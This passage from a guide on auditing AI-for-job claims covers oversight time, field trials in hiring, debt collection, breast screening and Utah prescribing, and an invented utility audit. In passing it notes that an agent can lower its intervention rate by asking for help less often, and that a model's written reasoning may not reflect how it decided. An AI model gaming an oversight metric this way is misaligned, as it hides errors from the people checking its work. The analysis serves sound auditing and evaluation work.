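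The agent still saves a lot of work in this example, and the utility might be delighted with it, but the saving is sensitive to errors. If another 5 per cent of closed contacts were unresolved, 425 more customers would return, and handling them would take 5,950 minutes, more than all the monitoring takes. More monitoring could therefore save time overall. Doubling it would take another 4,250 minutes, which the utility would recover if the extra monitoring prevented 304 returns, about a quarter of the total.

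Human time can also fall because service gets worse. If 500 of the 1,275 customers gave up instead of calling back, recorded human time would fall by 7,000 minutes. An auditor should check closed contacts directly instead of waiting for complaints, and report the abandoned problems next to the time saved.

Pal and Bhattacharya handle this by putting a price on errors as well as on human attention. In their formula, the expected cost of a case is

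(*a* × steps) + ((*h* − *a*) × steps that go to a person) + (*p* × errors the agent makes alone)

where *a* is the cost of an automated step, *h* the cost of a step that a person takes, and *p* the penalty for an error. In their simulation, raising the entropy limit from 1.5 to 2.25 bits cut the average number of human steps per purchase from 3.02 to 1.90. It also cut the share of purchases without an unreferred mismatch from 55.6 to 45.2 per cent. An agent can evidently achieve a lower intervention rate just by asking for help less often, so an intervention rate means little without the error rate from the same period.

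The utility's account still omits work that is not tied to any one contact, such as writing the agent's instructions and updating them when tariffs change. If two employees do this full time, at 160 hours a month each, they add 19,200 minutes and the saving falls from 50 to 26 per cent. At a utility with ten times as many contacts, the same two employees would reduce the saving only to 47 per cent. A vendor's results at a large customer may therefore overstate what a small one will save.

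### When people can't keep up with agents

An agent that answers phones produces short exchanges that are easy to check, but code and long documents take more work to check. In a study of Anthropic's workforce, Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026 agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. They counted only interactive sessions that employees directed, added together the hours of agents working in parallel, and excluded waits of more than 30 minutes. They assumed that employees worked 40 hours a week.

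This ratio is good evidence that Anthropic uses agents heavily, but it does not mean that agents did six-sevenths of the company's work. Ten agents that each search the same files for an hour add ten hours, even if nobody uses what they find. The ratio would be lower if employees worked more than 40 hours, and higher if it included agents that run without an employee directing them. Showing that agents do a job also requires knowing how many hours people still spend on it.

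Those hours are hard to reduce, because agents depend on people's attention. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that waiting for a person's input took up 80 per cent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic. The share of interactive sessions devoted to "meta-work", such as writing instructions for agents and monitoring what they do, rose from 10 to 22 per cent. An automatic classifier estimated this share, which counts sessions rather than working time, from one-line summaries.

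Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write, at 250 words a minute. For non-technical staff it would take half the working week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the weekly hours by department:

| Department | Hours to read one person's agent output for a week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
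| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has only 168 hours, so the engineers and researchers cannot be reading all of the output. They probably don't need to, since much of it is likely intermediate work. But if a vendor with a similar volume of output promises that a person reviews everything its agents produce, the auditor should ask how many words each reviewer reads per hour.

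Unread output can still be good. Wilmers and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written code from the same month and the same part of the codebase, and found no difference in how often the two were later deleted or reverted. This is encouraging evidence about employees and agents working together, but weaker evidence about agents alone, because employees chose what to delegate and could correct the result before it entered the codebase.

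Hochstein interprets the study using cognitive systems engineering, a field that grew out of research on automation in dangerous workplaces. The field's central idea is that automation changes people's work instead of simply reducing it. For example, staff at the utility spend hours reading the agent's transcripts and rewriting its instructions.

### How developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 experienced software developers how they supervise coding agents. They found four kinds of work:

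- setting limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete
- planning the task with the agent and splitting it into small pieces
- watching the agent while it runs
- reviewing the result afterwards

The developers rarely watched agents work, and most never chose to look at an agent's reasoning. They talked most about reviewing the result. Two said they had to restart the review after every correction, because an agent asked to fix one problem may also change something else. Counting interruptions during a run would therefore miss most of the human work, which happens before and after the run.

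Developers reviewed code more closely when more was at stake. One read and approved every line for a system that others relied on, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Many also took shortcuts, with some treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was right. These shortcuts save time but are risky, because the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

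The interviews date from July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. Agents have improved a lot since then and probably need less detailed instructions. The study is therefore a poor guide to how long oversight takes now, but it is useful for identifying which tasks take up that time. The utility's auditor could ask the staff who maintain the agent to record their time for a month, including time spent repeating tests after each change to its instructions.

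### Whether supervision disqualifies a claim

A vendor can fairly reply that employers supervise people too. Supervisors in a call centre listen to recorded calls, approve large credits and retrain staff who make mistakes, and people still accept that the representatives do their jobs. It would be unreasonable to accept an AI system only if nobody reviewed its work.

That reply would not have helped Presto, whose remote workers did the order taker's task on every order. A practical way to tell supervision from hidden labour is to ask what happens to a case if the person is away. Without Presto's workers, customers would have got no food. If the utility's monitors were away for a day, the agent would still close its contacts, but its mistakes would go unnoticed for longer. So a check that must happen before the customer gets an answer is an intervention, while a later check on a sample of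 calls is supervision. The account of human time should include both.

If a representative needed a supervisor's approval for credits above a certain amount and the agent needs it too, the approval was already part of how the utility did this work. The auditor should record approvals separately for both and count any beyond those the representative needed against the agent. A reviewer who changes one answer in a hundred is supervising, but one who changes a third of them is doing part of the job. No natural threshold separates the two, so the auditor should report the share of reviewed cases that reviewers changed.

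A fair comparison also includes the supervision that people received. Suppose supervisors used to spend 0.4 minutes per contact checking representatives' work. The old total rises from 80,000 to 84,000 minutes, and the new one rises from 40,100 to 41,210 because people still handle 2,775 contacts. The saving is 51 per cent instead of 50, so leaving out the old supervision barely affected the result. The omission would matter more in a job where people need close supervision, such as one with many trainees.

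Supervision may shrink as a system builds up a record, much as it does for new staff. In a Utah pilot, for example, physicians check fewer of an AI's prescriptions over time. But a claim that a system does the job now has to include the supervision it currently gets, and any expected reduction is a forecast.

There is also good reason to supervise an agent more closely than a person. An agent can repeat one mistake in every similar call, whereas 200 representatives make different mistakes, and an update can introduce a new one overnight. Suppose a fault affects one contact in 200, or about 42 of the 8,500 that the agent closes in a month. If reviewers check a random 2 per cent, or 170 contacts, they have a 57 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once (1 − 0.995¹⁷⁰). For a 95 per cent chance, they would need to check about 600 contacts. At seven minutes each, this would take 4,200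 minutes, almost exactly the monitoring time in the utility's account.

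## Trials that assign real cases to AI or to people

Halving the human time per contact isn't worthwhile for the utility if callers get worse service. Premise 7 is that the results are at least as good as those of the people who did the work before. The most reliable test of this premise is a field trial, an experiment that assigns real cases in a working business or clinic to AI or to people.

### What people would have achieved

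An AI agent's log shows what happened on the calls it took, but not what human representatives would have achieved on them, because each call is handled only once. An auditor needs to know both to judge the agent.

The utility's testable claim compares the agent's error rates with the representatives' rates the year before. But a tariff rise or a cold winter could increase repeat calls no matter who answers the phone. Comparing the agent with the representatives who now work beside it is worse, because they get the calls the agent couldn't finish.

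Random assignment avoids both problems. A computer randomly decides whether the AI or a person takes each call, so both get about the same mix of easy and hard calls. Any remaining imbalance is due to chance and tends to shrink as the trial grows.

A recruitment experiment shows what can go wrong when applicants choose their own interviewer. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) had a computer assign job applicants to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of those who made a choice, 78 per cent took the AI. They averaged 3.14 out of 6 on a language test, against 3.37 for those who chose a recruiter. If the firm had offered everyone the choice and compared the results, the AI would have looked like a worse interviewer partly because weaker applicants were more likely to choose it.

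Jabarian and Henkel registered the trial as *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025) the day before the first applications came in, and filed an analysis plan, so that the outcome measures would be set before they saw any data. The registry also holds a corrected plan dated 25 March 2025, when the trial was already running. An auditor would want to compare the two plans.

### Seventy thousand job applications

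The firm in the experiment, PSG Global Solutions, recruits entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines for large US and European companies. It received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and 67,056 of them were eligible. The AI agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants who completed the interview then took a standardised test. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test score and decided whether to offer a job.

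The main comparison leaves out the applicants who had a choice:

| Share of all applicants assigned | Recruiter (13,557) | AI (40,103) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

The 12 per cent gain amounts to one extra offer per 100 applicants, though allowing for chance, the true figure is probably between 0.5 and 1.6. The gain in retention comes from more people starting, since about 82 per cent of those who started in each group were still there a month later (626 of 763 and 2,172 of 2,653).

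More offers are not necessarily a better result, because recruiters made every hiring decision and knew which interviews the AI had conducted. They scored those interviews slightly higher than their own, 2.01 against 1.90 on a three-point scale, and may have judged them more leniently. If so, the extra hires would probably do worse at work. The retention figures show no sign of that, and Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a revised version of the paper, also report no decline in new hires' productivity. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be worse.

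The agent had technical difficulties in 7 per cent of its interviews, and 5 per cent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. The table still counts these applicants in the AI group. Without them, it would compare everyone assigned a recruiter with only those whose AI interviews went smoothly. The distortion can be large. *Better Together* (2025) describes another hiring experiment, in which only 1,108 of the 4,323 applicants invited to an AI interview completed it. Those who completed it were probably keener on the job than the rest.

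AI interviews also shortened the wait for an interview but lengthened the wait for a hiring decision. Among successful applicants who had applied remotely, the median wait for an interview was 0.3 days with the AI and 0.5 days with a recruiter. The median time from interview to hiring decision was 6.7 days after AI interviews and 2.6 days after recruiter interviews. The time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 without it.

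These figures measure days of waiting, not the minutes recruiters spent on each review. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview cost $2.48 with a recruiter and as little as $1.30 with the AI, so a $10,000 set-up fee would pay for itself after 8,475 interviews. They do not list any extra review time among the AI's costs, but an account of human minutes like the utility's would have to include it.

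The trial is strong evidence that an AI agent can take over interviewing in this kind of recruitment without lowering the quality of hires. Recruiters still judged every applicant, so it isn't evidence that AI can do a recruiter's job. Jabarian cautions in Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

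### Debt collection in China

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in another kind of phone work, debt collection. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, they studied a Chinese online lender that uses both people and AI to call borrowers who miss a payment. The debts entered collection between April 2021 and late 2022.

The AI caller was much more primitive than current voice agents. The lender had introduced it in 2018, and borrowers could easily tell that its voice was synthetic. It sorted their replies into seven broad categories and answered from scripts. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent built on a 2026 voice model would perform, though its design is still instructive.

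Each month the lender set aside a random tenth of its larger new cases and split them into two halves, again at random. In one half, people made all the calls. In the other, the AI called from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and people took over on the sixth. Choi and colleagues compared how much of the overdue amount each group had repaid, with a discount for late payment:

| Days after the due date | Gap between AI-first and people-only |
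|---|---|
| 2 | 9 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 2 points |
| 30 | 0.8 points |
| 360 | 0.7 points |

Human callers quickly made up most of the shortfall, but a year later the borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid about 1 per cent less. They were also one to two percentage points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments, an effect that could not be detected by measuring only repayment of the original debt.

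The lender left nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less outstanding to the AI, which kept calling until they were paid. The lender passed larger debts to people by the sixth day at the latest. A debt of 299 yuan is much like one of 301, so comparing cases just either side of the limit comes close to a random trial. The AI was about nine points behind after a month and five points behind after a year.

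The AI and the human callers followed different procedures, so the comparison doesn't reflect ability alone. People called more often, and before April 2022 they were much more likely to call a borrower's relatives or colleagues. From April 2022, neither the AI nor people called these contacts before the fifth day, and the AI was still 9.4 points behind after four days. Choi and colleagues estimate that the longer gaps between the AI's calls explain about 1.7 points of its 8.8-point shortfall on the first day of calling.

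The conversations differed more. Among first calls that borrowers answered, the share that led to a promise to pay was 21 percentage points lower when the AI called, and borrowers broke promises to the AI more often. People may feel less bound by a promise to a machine. If so, a better voice might not help unless borrowers believed they were talking to a person.

Choi and colleagues also checked whether any weak first call does lasting damage. Borrowers first called on a weekend or by an inexperienced employee repaid less at first but caught up within days. This suggests that the lasting damage is particular to the AI, but the comparison is inconclusive because even these weaker human calls were much more effective than the AI's.

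Upgrades made the AI better at collecting debts but did not clearly increase the lender's total collections. The largest improvement, in 2021, raised collections over the first five days by three points. But the AI had already collected the easier debts, so the people who took over on the sixth day collected about two points less than before. An employer that measured only the AI's calls would have credited the upgrade with nearly all of the three points.

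An AI that gets worse results than people may still be worth using if it costs much less. After Choi and colleagues subtracted callers' pay, the AI did about as well as people on small debts in the long run, but it was still behind on larger debts when they weighted those by value. Their calculation omits the cost of recruiting and managing more than 2,000 callers, which makes people look better, and the cost of developing the software, which makes the AI look better. A claim that the AI gets results as good as people's would fail for both small and large debts, because saving on wages does not change the amount collected.

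### Why the two results differ

Progress in AI probably explains part of the difference, since the interview agent ran on a large language model and the debt caller on scripts. The conversations also had different purposes. An applicant wants the job and has good reason to cooperate, while a debt collector has to persuade someone to pay. Recruiters also reviewed each AI interview before anything depended on it, whereas the AI's call to a borrower affected the borrower immediately. Because the two trials differ in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show how much each difference matters.

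The utility's representatives do both kinds of work. A caller who asks why a bill has doubled wants the conversation to succeed, but a customer who is behind on payments may not. The utility should therefore expect different results for billing questions and payment plans, and report them separately.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI could also affect the results. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as skilled employees did, but sales fell by 80 per cent when the callers said at the start that they were AI. PSG's agent also said that it was AI, with no sign of a similar loss. A trial has to use the same opening words that the system will use afterwards.

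### Proving that AI is no worse

Both phone trials tested whether AI and people differ, but Premise 7 requires evidence that the AI is not worse, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that. Suppose representatives solve 80 of 100 randomly assigned calls and the AI agent solves 70 of another 100. The difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard, yet the data are compatible with the agent being anywhere from 22 percentage points worse to 2 points better. A vendor with a poor product could therefore report no significant difference just by running a small trial.

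A non-inferiority trial starts from the assumption that the AI is unacceptably worse than people, and the data must show otherwise. Before it starts, the people running it fix a margin, the largest loss of quality they would accept. The AI passes only if every loss in the confidence interval, the range of plausible differences, is smaller than that margin. In the example, the agent would fail with a margin of five points, because it might be 22 points worse.

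The margin has to reflect how much worse a result the people affected would accept in return for a benefit such as shorter queues. It must also be smaller than the improvement representatives make over no help. If 75 per cent of billing problems would be resolved by the next bill without help, and representatives raise that to 80 per cent, an agent that achieved nothing would be only five points worse.

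Margins can also add up. If the utility tests each new version of its agent against the last one, with a margin of two points each time, five updates could lower quality by ten points without any version failing. Each version should therefore be compared with the representatives' original results.

A narrow margin requires many cases. The number needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

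where *p* is the success rate, which the formula assumes to be equal in both groups, and *d* is the margin. The figure 1.96 limits to 2.5 per cent the chance of passing an agent that is worse by exactly the margin. The figure 1.28 gives an agent that really is as good as people a 90 per cent chance of passing, which statisticians call the power of the trial. With a success rate of 80 per cent:

| Margin | Cases in each group | Time needed at 10,000 contacts a month |
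|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 33,600 | 7 months |
| 2 points | 8,400 | 7 weeks |
| 5 points | 1,350 | 8 days |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases. A call centre can manage that, but a law firm with 300 cases a year cannot.

Even with 8,400 cases per group, an agent that is truly one point worse than people has only a little more than a one-in-three chance of passing a trial with a two-point margin. Failing a trial of that size is therefore weak evidence that the agent is unacceptable, and the verdict should be "not shown".

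Trials take too long for rare cases. If the utility gets 20 reports of gas leaks a month, a trial of leak reports alone would take 11 years even with a five-point margin, which is too wide for gas leaks. Staged calls by actors are more useful here, although test results may not predict performance on real calls.

Running a trial carelessly usually makes it harder to show that something works, but it can make it easier to show non-inferiority, because it blurs the difference between the groups. Suppose the agent's resolution rate is three percentage points lower than the representatives'. If staff quietly take over a random third of its calls as soon as they begin, the measured gap falls to two points. The utility should count every call in the group the computer assigned it to, because that measures the service callers get. But it should also report how many calls in the AI group were finished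 by people, because otherwise readers would credit the agent with their work.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best model for such a trial comes from medicine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), led by the radiologist Kristina Lång, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one that used AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

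The easiest outcome to count was cancers detected at screening, with 6.4 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the comparison group. But some cancers that screening detects would never have caused harm, so a higher detection rate isn't necessarily better. The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due. Many of these were missed at screening or grew quickly, and counting them took two years of follow-up.

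The investigators set the margin at 20 per cent, so the rate of interval cancers in the AI group could be at most a fifth higher than in the standard group. The result, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, was 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18. Its upper end was just below the limit of 1.20, even though the AI group had fewer interval cancers, because there were only about 175 in the whole trial. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group.

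The utility could copy most of this design. It could measure an outcome that matters to customers, such as whether the bill was right three months later, even though the share of calls the agent closes is easier to count. The MASAI investigators also checked safety partway through, after about 80,000 women, against a minimum detection rate they had fixed in advance. The utility could likewise decide beforehand which errors would stop its trial.

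MASAI also shows why a margin sometimes has to be relative. A loss of two percentage points is modest when 80 per cent of calls succeed, but the same margin for interval cancers would have allowed the rate to rise from 1.76 to 21.76 per 1,000, more than twelve times as high.

A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI. The trial supports using software to decide how many radiologists look at each image, but it does not show that software can do a radiologist's job.

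### Prescriptions in Utah

A company can also start with close human review and relax it as evidence builds up. Utah began a pilot of this kind in October 2026, when it let software from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
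- In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the software prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a clinician.

To move to the second stage, the software needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage would add about 500 patients, for a total of 600. Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but those were not live patients in the pilot.

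Under the 95 per cent bound used for work samples, 100 cases without a serious error would rule out a serious-error rate above 3 per cent, and 500 would rule out a rate above 0.6 per cent, or about one patient in 167. If 100,000 people later used the software, serious harm to as many as 600 of them would still be consistent with the pilot's results. The risk with acne creams is probably far lower, but the 500 cases alone could not show that.

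The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error and that the first patients resemble later ones. People who sign up for a new app in its first weeks may be younger or healthier than those who join later. Reviewers who see the software's plan before forming their own view may be too quick to agree with it.

A system could meet the requirement of 95 per cent agreement with five disagreements in 100 cases even if its true rate of disagreement were about 10 per cent. Disagreements also vary in seriousness, from a trivial choice between two similar creams to a missed allergy.

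Unlike MASAI, the Utah pilot has no comparison group. Some acne clears up on its own, and physicians sometimes prescribe the wrong treatment, so even an excellent record would not show whether patients did as well as they would have with a dermatologist. Agreement with physicians shows only that the software makes similar choices. That may be enough to let a service continue for a low-risk treatment, but premise 7 requires stronger evidence.

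Utah's earlier pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, has drawn stronger objections. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Finding no errors in all 1,250 would rule out error rates above 0.24 per cent. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that in designs like this, human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) defends the pilot as a controlled test, but "controlled" here means limited and supervised, since nobody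 assigns patients to a comparison group.

The objection is persuasive where a rare error could be fatal, because occasional sampling will probably miss such an error. It is weaker for acne creams, but even there the review should return to an earlier stage after a major update, because the 500 clean cases would come from a version no longer in use.

It also matters who reviews the decisions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software's decisions generally matched physicians' judgement in the first five months. The sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own. The state has since begun an independent review.

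### From one trial to other employers and later versions

A trial result is evidence about the setting where the trial was run. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, notes that Jabarian and Henkel's trial covers one recruitment provider, one labour market and one family of jobs. Its 70,000 applications make the result for PSG more precise, but they don't show anything about a firm that hires engineers in Germany. The utility has to run its own trial, or at least find one with similar customers, software and rules.

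While a utility still has representatives, it should run a trial that assigns calls either to them or to the AI. Once it has dismissed them, it can compare the AI only with old records.

The vendor may also replace the model just as a trial ends. The Chinese lender addressed this by repeating the random split every month. The utility could keep sending a random 5 per cent of calls to people. With 10,000 calls a month, that is 500 calls, or about 67 hours of work at 8 minutes each. After one month the utility would know the difference in success rates between the AI and people only to within about 3.6 points, but after a year it would know it to within about one point. It would detect a sudden large failure quickly and a slow decline eventually.

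Follow-up also has to be long enough for harm to appear. PSG measures retention after one month, which captures only early departures, but Jabarian and Henkel cite estimates that up to 60 per cent of US call-centre workers leave within a year. The harm in the debt-collection study showed up in payments over the following 12 months.

All these trials still cover only part of a role. Separate trials for each task would miss the work between tasks, so the utility could randomly assign whole households to the agent or to the representatives for a year. The assigned side would handle every call, letter, dispute and payment plan from the household, and the agent would have whatever human help it normally gets.

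This takes more contacts, because contacts from the same household are not independent. If each household gets in touch three times a year and outcomes within a household have a correlation of 0.2, each group needs about 11,800 contacts instead of 8,400, an increase of 40 per cent. The utility receives more than that in about two months, but it would run the trial for the full year to include the storms.

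## An audit from claim to verdict

The utility's trial would show whether households do as well with the voice agent as with representatives. It would not show who else works on the agent's calls, how much of the representatives' old work lies outside those calls, or whether the software used in spring is still in use in autumn. An audit has to settle all of these questions and reach a verdict that others can rely on. Both the utility and the audit results below are invented.

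### Rules that accountants already have

Accountants routinely check other people's claims, including claims unrelated to money. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the international standard for such checks on anything except past financial results. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that AI auditors should adopt it instead of inventing their own rules on independence, evidence and reporting. Brown has an interest in the matter because his firm, BABL AI, works in AI auditing. But the head of technology policy at ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, also says that the standard can apply to AI, though she sees a debate to be had (*Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*).

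An auditor may accept the work only if there is no reason to doubt their independence. At the utility, that excludes the vendor, any consultant who helped choose the agent, and anyone whose fee depends on the result. The auditor need not be an accountant, but must follow ethical and quality rules at least as demanding as an accountant's. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, the British market for AI assurance has over 524 companies.

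An error is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who rely on the report. Its size and nature both matter. A credit that is $3 too high is trivial, but the same mistake on 50,000 bills costs $150,000, so auditors add up small errors. A single gas-leak report that never reaches the emergency team is material by its nature. The employer usually pays for such errors. Pal and Bhattacharya note that Air Canada was found liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares.

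The standard offers two levels of assurance. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to give an opinion on the claim itself. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* notes that even then some risk of a wrong conclusion remains.

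The difference is large in practice. About one in 500 of the agent's calls reports a gas leak, so a quick review of 60 random calls would have only an 11 per cent chance of including one. A report that nothing had come to light would be true, but almost useless for judging how the agent handles the most dangerous calls. A public claim that an AI system does a job therefore needs reasonable assurance. According to Brown, the European Union requires that level for audits of very large online platforms.

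### Rewriting the claim so that it can fail

Under the standard, the criteria for judging a claim must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and readers of the report must be able to see them. The share of calls that the agent closes would fail on relevance, and a measure that ignored letters would be incomplete. The auditor and the utility agree on this version:

- From January to December, the agent performs all 20 tasks of the household representatives.
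- People step in on at most 5 per cent of contacts, whoever employs them.
- Wrong answers and repeat contacts are at most two percentage points more common than among similar households that representatives serve.
- The agent misses no more reports of gas leaks than representatives do.

The third condition replaces the earlier version's comparison with the previous year. The fourth is separate because leak reports are too rare to affect an average.

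By October, when the results on disputed bills look poor, the utility may ask to limit the claim to routine calls. The standard allows a change of terms only with reasonable justification, and the auditor may not disregard evidence collected before the change. The auditor can add a verdict on the narrower claim but must still report on the original one.

### The job by the hour

A job analysis done before the agent arrived gives the hours that each kind of work took in a representative's 40-hour week:

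| Work | Hours a week | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 16 routine tasks, by phone | 22 | 55% |
| Disputed bills | 6 | 15% |
| Payment plans | 3.5 | 9% |
| Letters to customers in arrears | 5 | 12% |
| Chasing missing meter readings | 3.5 | 9% |

Leak reports are one of the 16 routine tasks, but the auditor lists them separately because of the danger.

The table already disproves part of the claim. The agent only answers the phone, so it does none of the last two tasks, which took 8.5 hours. The auditor could stop here and reject the claim, but the utility also wants to know how much of the job the agent does.

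### Which premises need new evidence

The four kinds of evidence support different premises. The times and costs in the last two rows are rough estimates for a utility of this size.

| Premise | Task lists | Work-sample tests | Usage logs and company records | Field trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The listed tasks cover the job | main evidence, once checked at the employer | none | reveal work missing from the list | only if the trial assigns whole households |
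| 2. Professional standard | none | main evidence before deployment | weak, unless qualified people grade a sample | strong for common cases, weak for rare ones |
| 3. Tasks together, repeatedly, among people | none | only from simulated days and repeated attempts | show reopened cases and repeat contacts | strong if the trial lasts for months |
| 4. Test performance transfers | none | supply the test score | supply results at work to compare with it | supply the most reliable results to compare with it |
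| 5. People use the system | none | none | main evidence | none, because the trial decides who gets the AI |
| 6. No hidden people | none | only if the auditor can rule out human help during the test | main evidence | only if the trial records all help |
| 7. Results as good as people's | none | compare pieces of work, not what happens to customers | weak without a comparison group | main evidence |
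| Time | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 6 to 12 months |
| Cost | two analysts, full time | 70 hours of staged calls, plus scripts | one analyst, full time | up to one extra representative, plus 680 hours of judging |

The agent is already at work, so the auditor can take the route from the workplace and needs only premises 1, 5, 6 and 7. The job analysis covers premise 1. Existing phone records establish premise 5 by showing that the agent takes 10,000 of the 12,500 contacts a month from the households assigned to it. Staffing records should establish premise 6 if they are complete. Premise 7 needs a trial, so for every ten households that the utility assigns to the agent, a computer assigns one to representatives, who handle everything that household needs.

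Tests fill one gap. Real leak reports are too few to judge the agent on, so the auditor also stages some.

### Records to request

The FTC's order against DoNotPay, the company with the "robot lawyer", is a useful model because it lists the records that the company must keep. FTC requires personnel records for everyone who works on the service, "whether as an employee or otherwise", with job titles, dates and any reason for termination. It also requires complaints and refund requests, including those that arrive through third parties. The utility's auditor asks for the same records and adds several:

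- the raw log of every contact, with the user account behind each change to a customer's record
- staff rosters, overtime, and the invoices and contracts of every outside supplier
- all tests of the agent, including unfavourable ones
- a dated list of every version of the model, its instructions, its connected tools and its spending limits

*Response to Consultation*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, recommends keeping records of what the system received and did, the permissions it used, and every human approval or override. The auditor does not need the model's written reasoning, which the same document warns may not reflect how the system reached its answer.

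The auditor then checks the records against one another. The phone company's count of incoming calls shows whether the vendor's log is complete. Suppliers can confirm how many people they assign to the utility. At this utility, the invoices reveal a contractor whose staff read transcripts of closed calls, but the user accounts show that they never enter anything while a caller is waiting. Their work is therefore supervision, and their minutes count as human time.

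ISAE 3000 warns against discussing detailed procedures with the organisation under audit, because that can make them too predictable. The auditor tells the utility which records to keep but not which calls the sample will include.

### Which version the audit covers

The version list shows that the vendor replaced the underlying model at the end of June. AIUC would count this as a material change, as it would new instructions, tools, permissions, data sources or kinds of customer. It generally prefers to reassess only what the change affects, if the rest demonstrably stays the same. A new model can affect every answer, so the auditor bases the results on July to December.

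Suppliers don't always announce changes, so the auditor replays the same 200 recorded requests to the agent every month and would ask the vendor about any sudden shift in the answers.

Six months of data cannot support a claim about a calendar year. These six months include the autumn storms but none of the bills that follow the coldest months, so the verdict has to include this limitation.

### The sample and its judges

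A simple random sample would consist mostly of address changes, so the auditor divides the calls into groups and samples the difficult groups more heavily. The utility's records help to define these groups. In the purchasing records that Pal and Bhattacharya analysed, 42 kinds of step became 668 kinds of situation once they also distinguished the type of item, the sum involved, and whether a person or a system had acted. About 1.7 per cent of decisions were in situations with fewer than 50 examples, and 12.5 per cent were in situations with fewer than 1,000. The utility could divide its calls by tariff, sum and type of request to find its rare cases, such as the old contract that only 300 households still have.

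Leak reports need another method, because the agent may have filed one under another category. The auditor has a language model search all 60,000 transcripts for any mention of a smell, a hiss or dizziness, and tells it to flag doubtful cases. Kirgis and colleagues recommend this for rare and harmful events, where missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm that a person can dismiss in a minute.

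| Agent's calls, July to December | Calls | Reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 47,880 | 1,000 | 20 (2%) |
| Disputed bills and payment plans | 12,000 | 400 | 48 (12%) |
| Gas leaks | 120 | 120 | 2 (1.7%) |

In the whole sample, 4.6 per cent of calls were wrong (70 of 1,520). This overestimates the error rate across all calls because the sample overrepresents difficult ones. Multiplying each group's error rate by its total number of calls and adding the results gives about 2,400 wrong calls out of 60,000, or 4.0 per cent.

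The judges also review 1,400 calls that representatives handled in the comparison group. They read transcripts with the greetings removed, along with the customer's account as it stood after the next bill. At the end they guess which calls the agent took. If they are right much more than half the time, they were not really blind, and the report has to include that.

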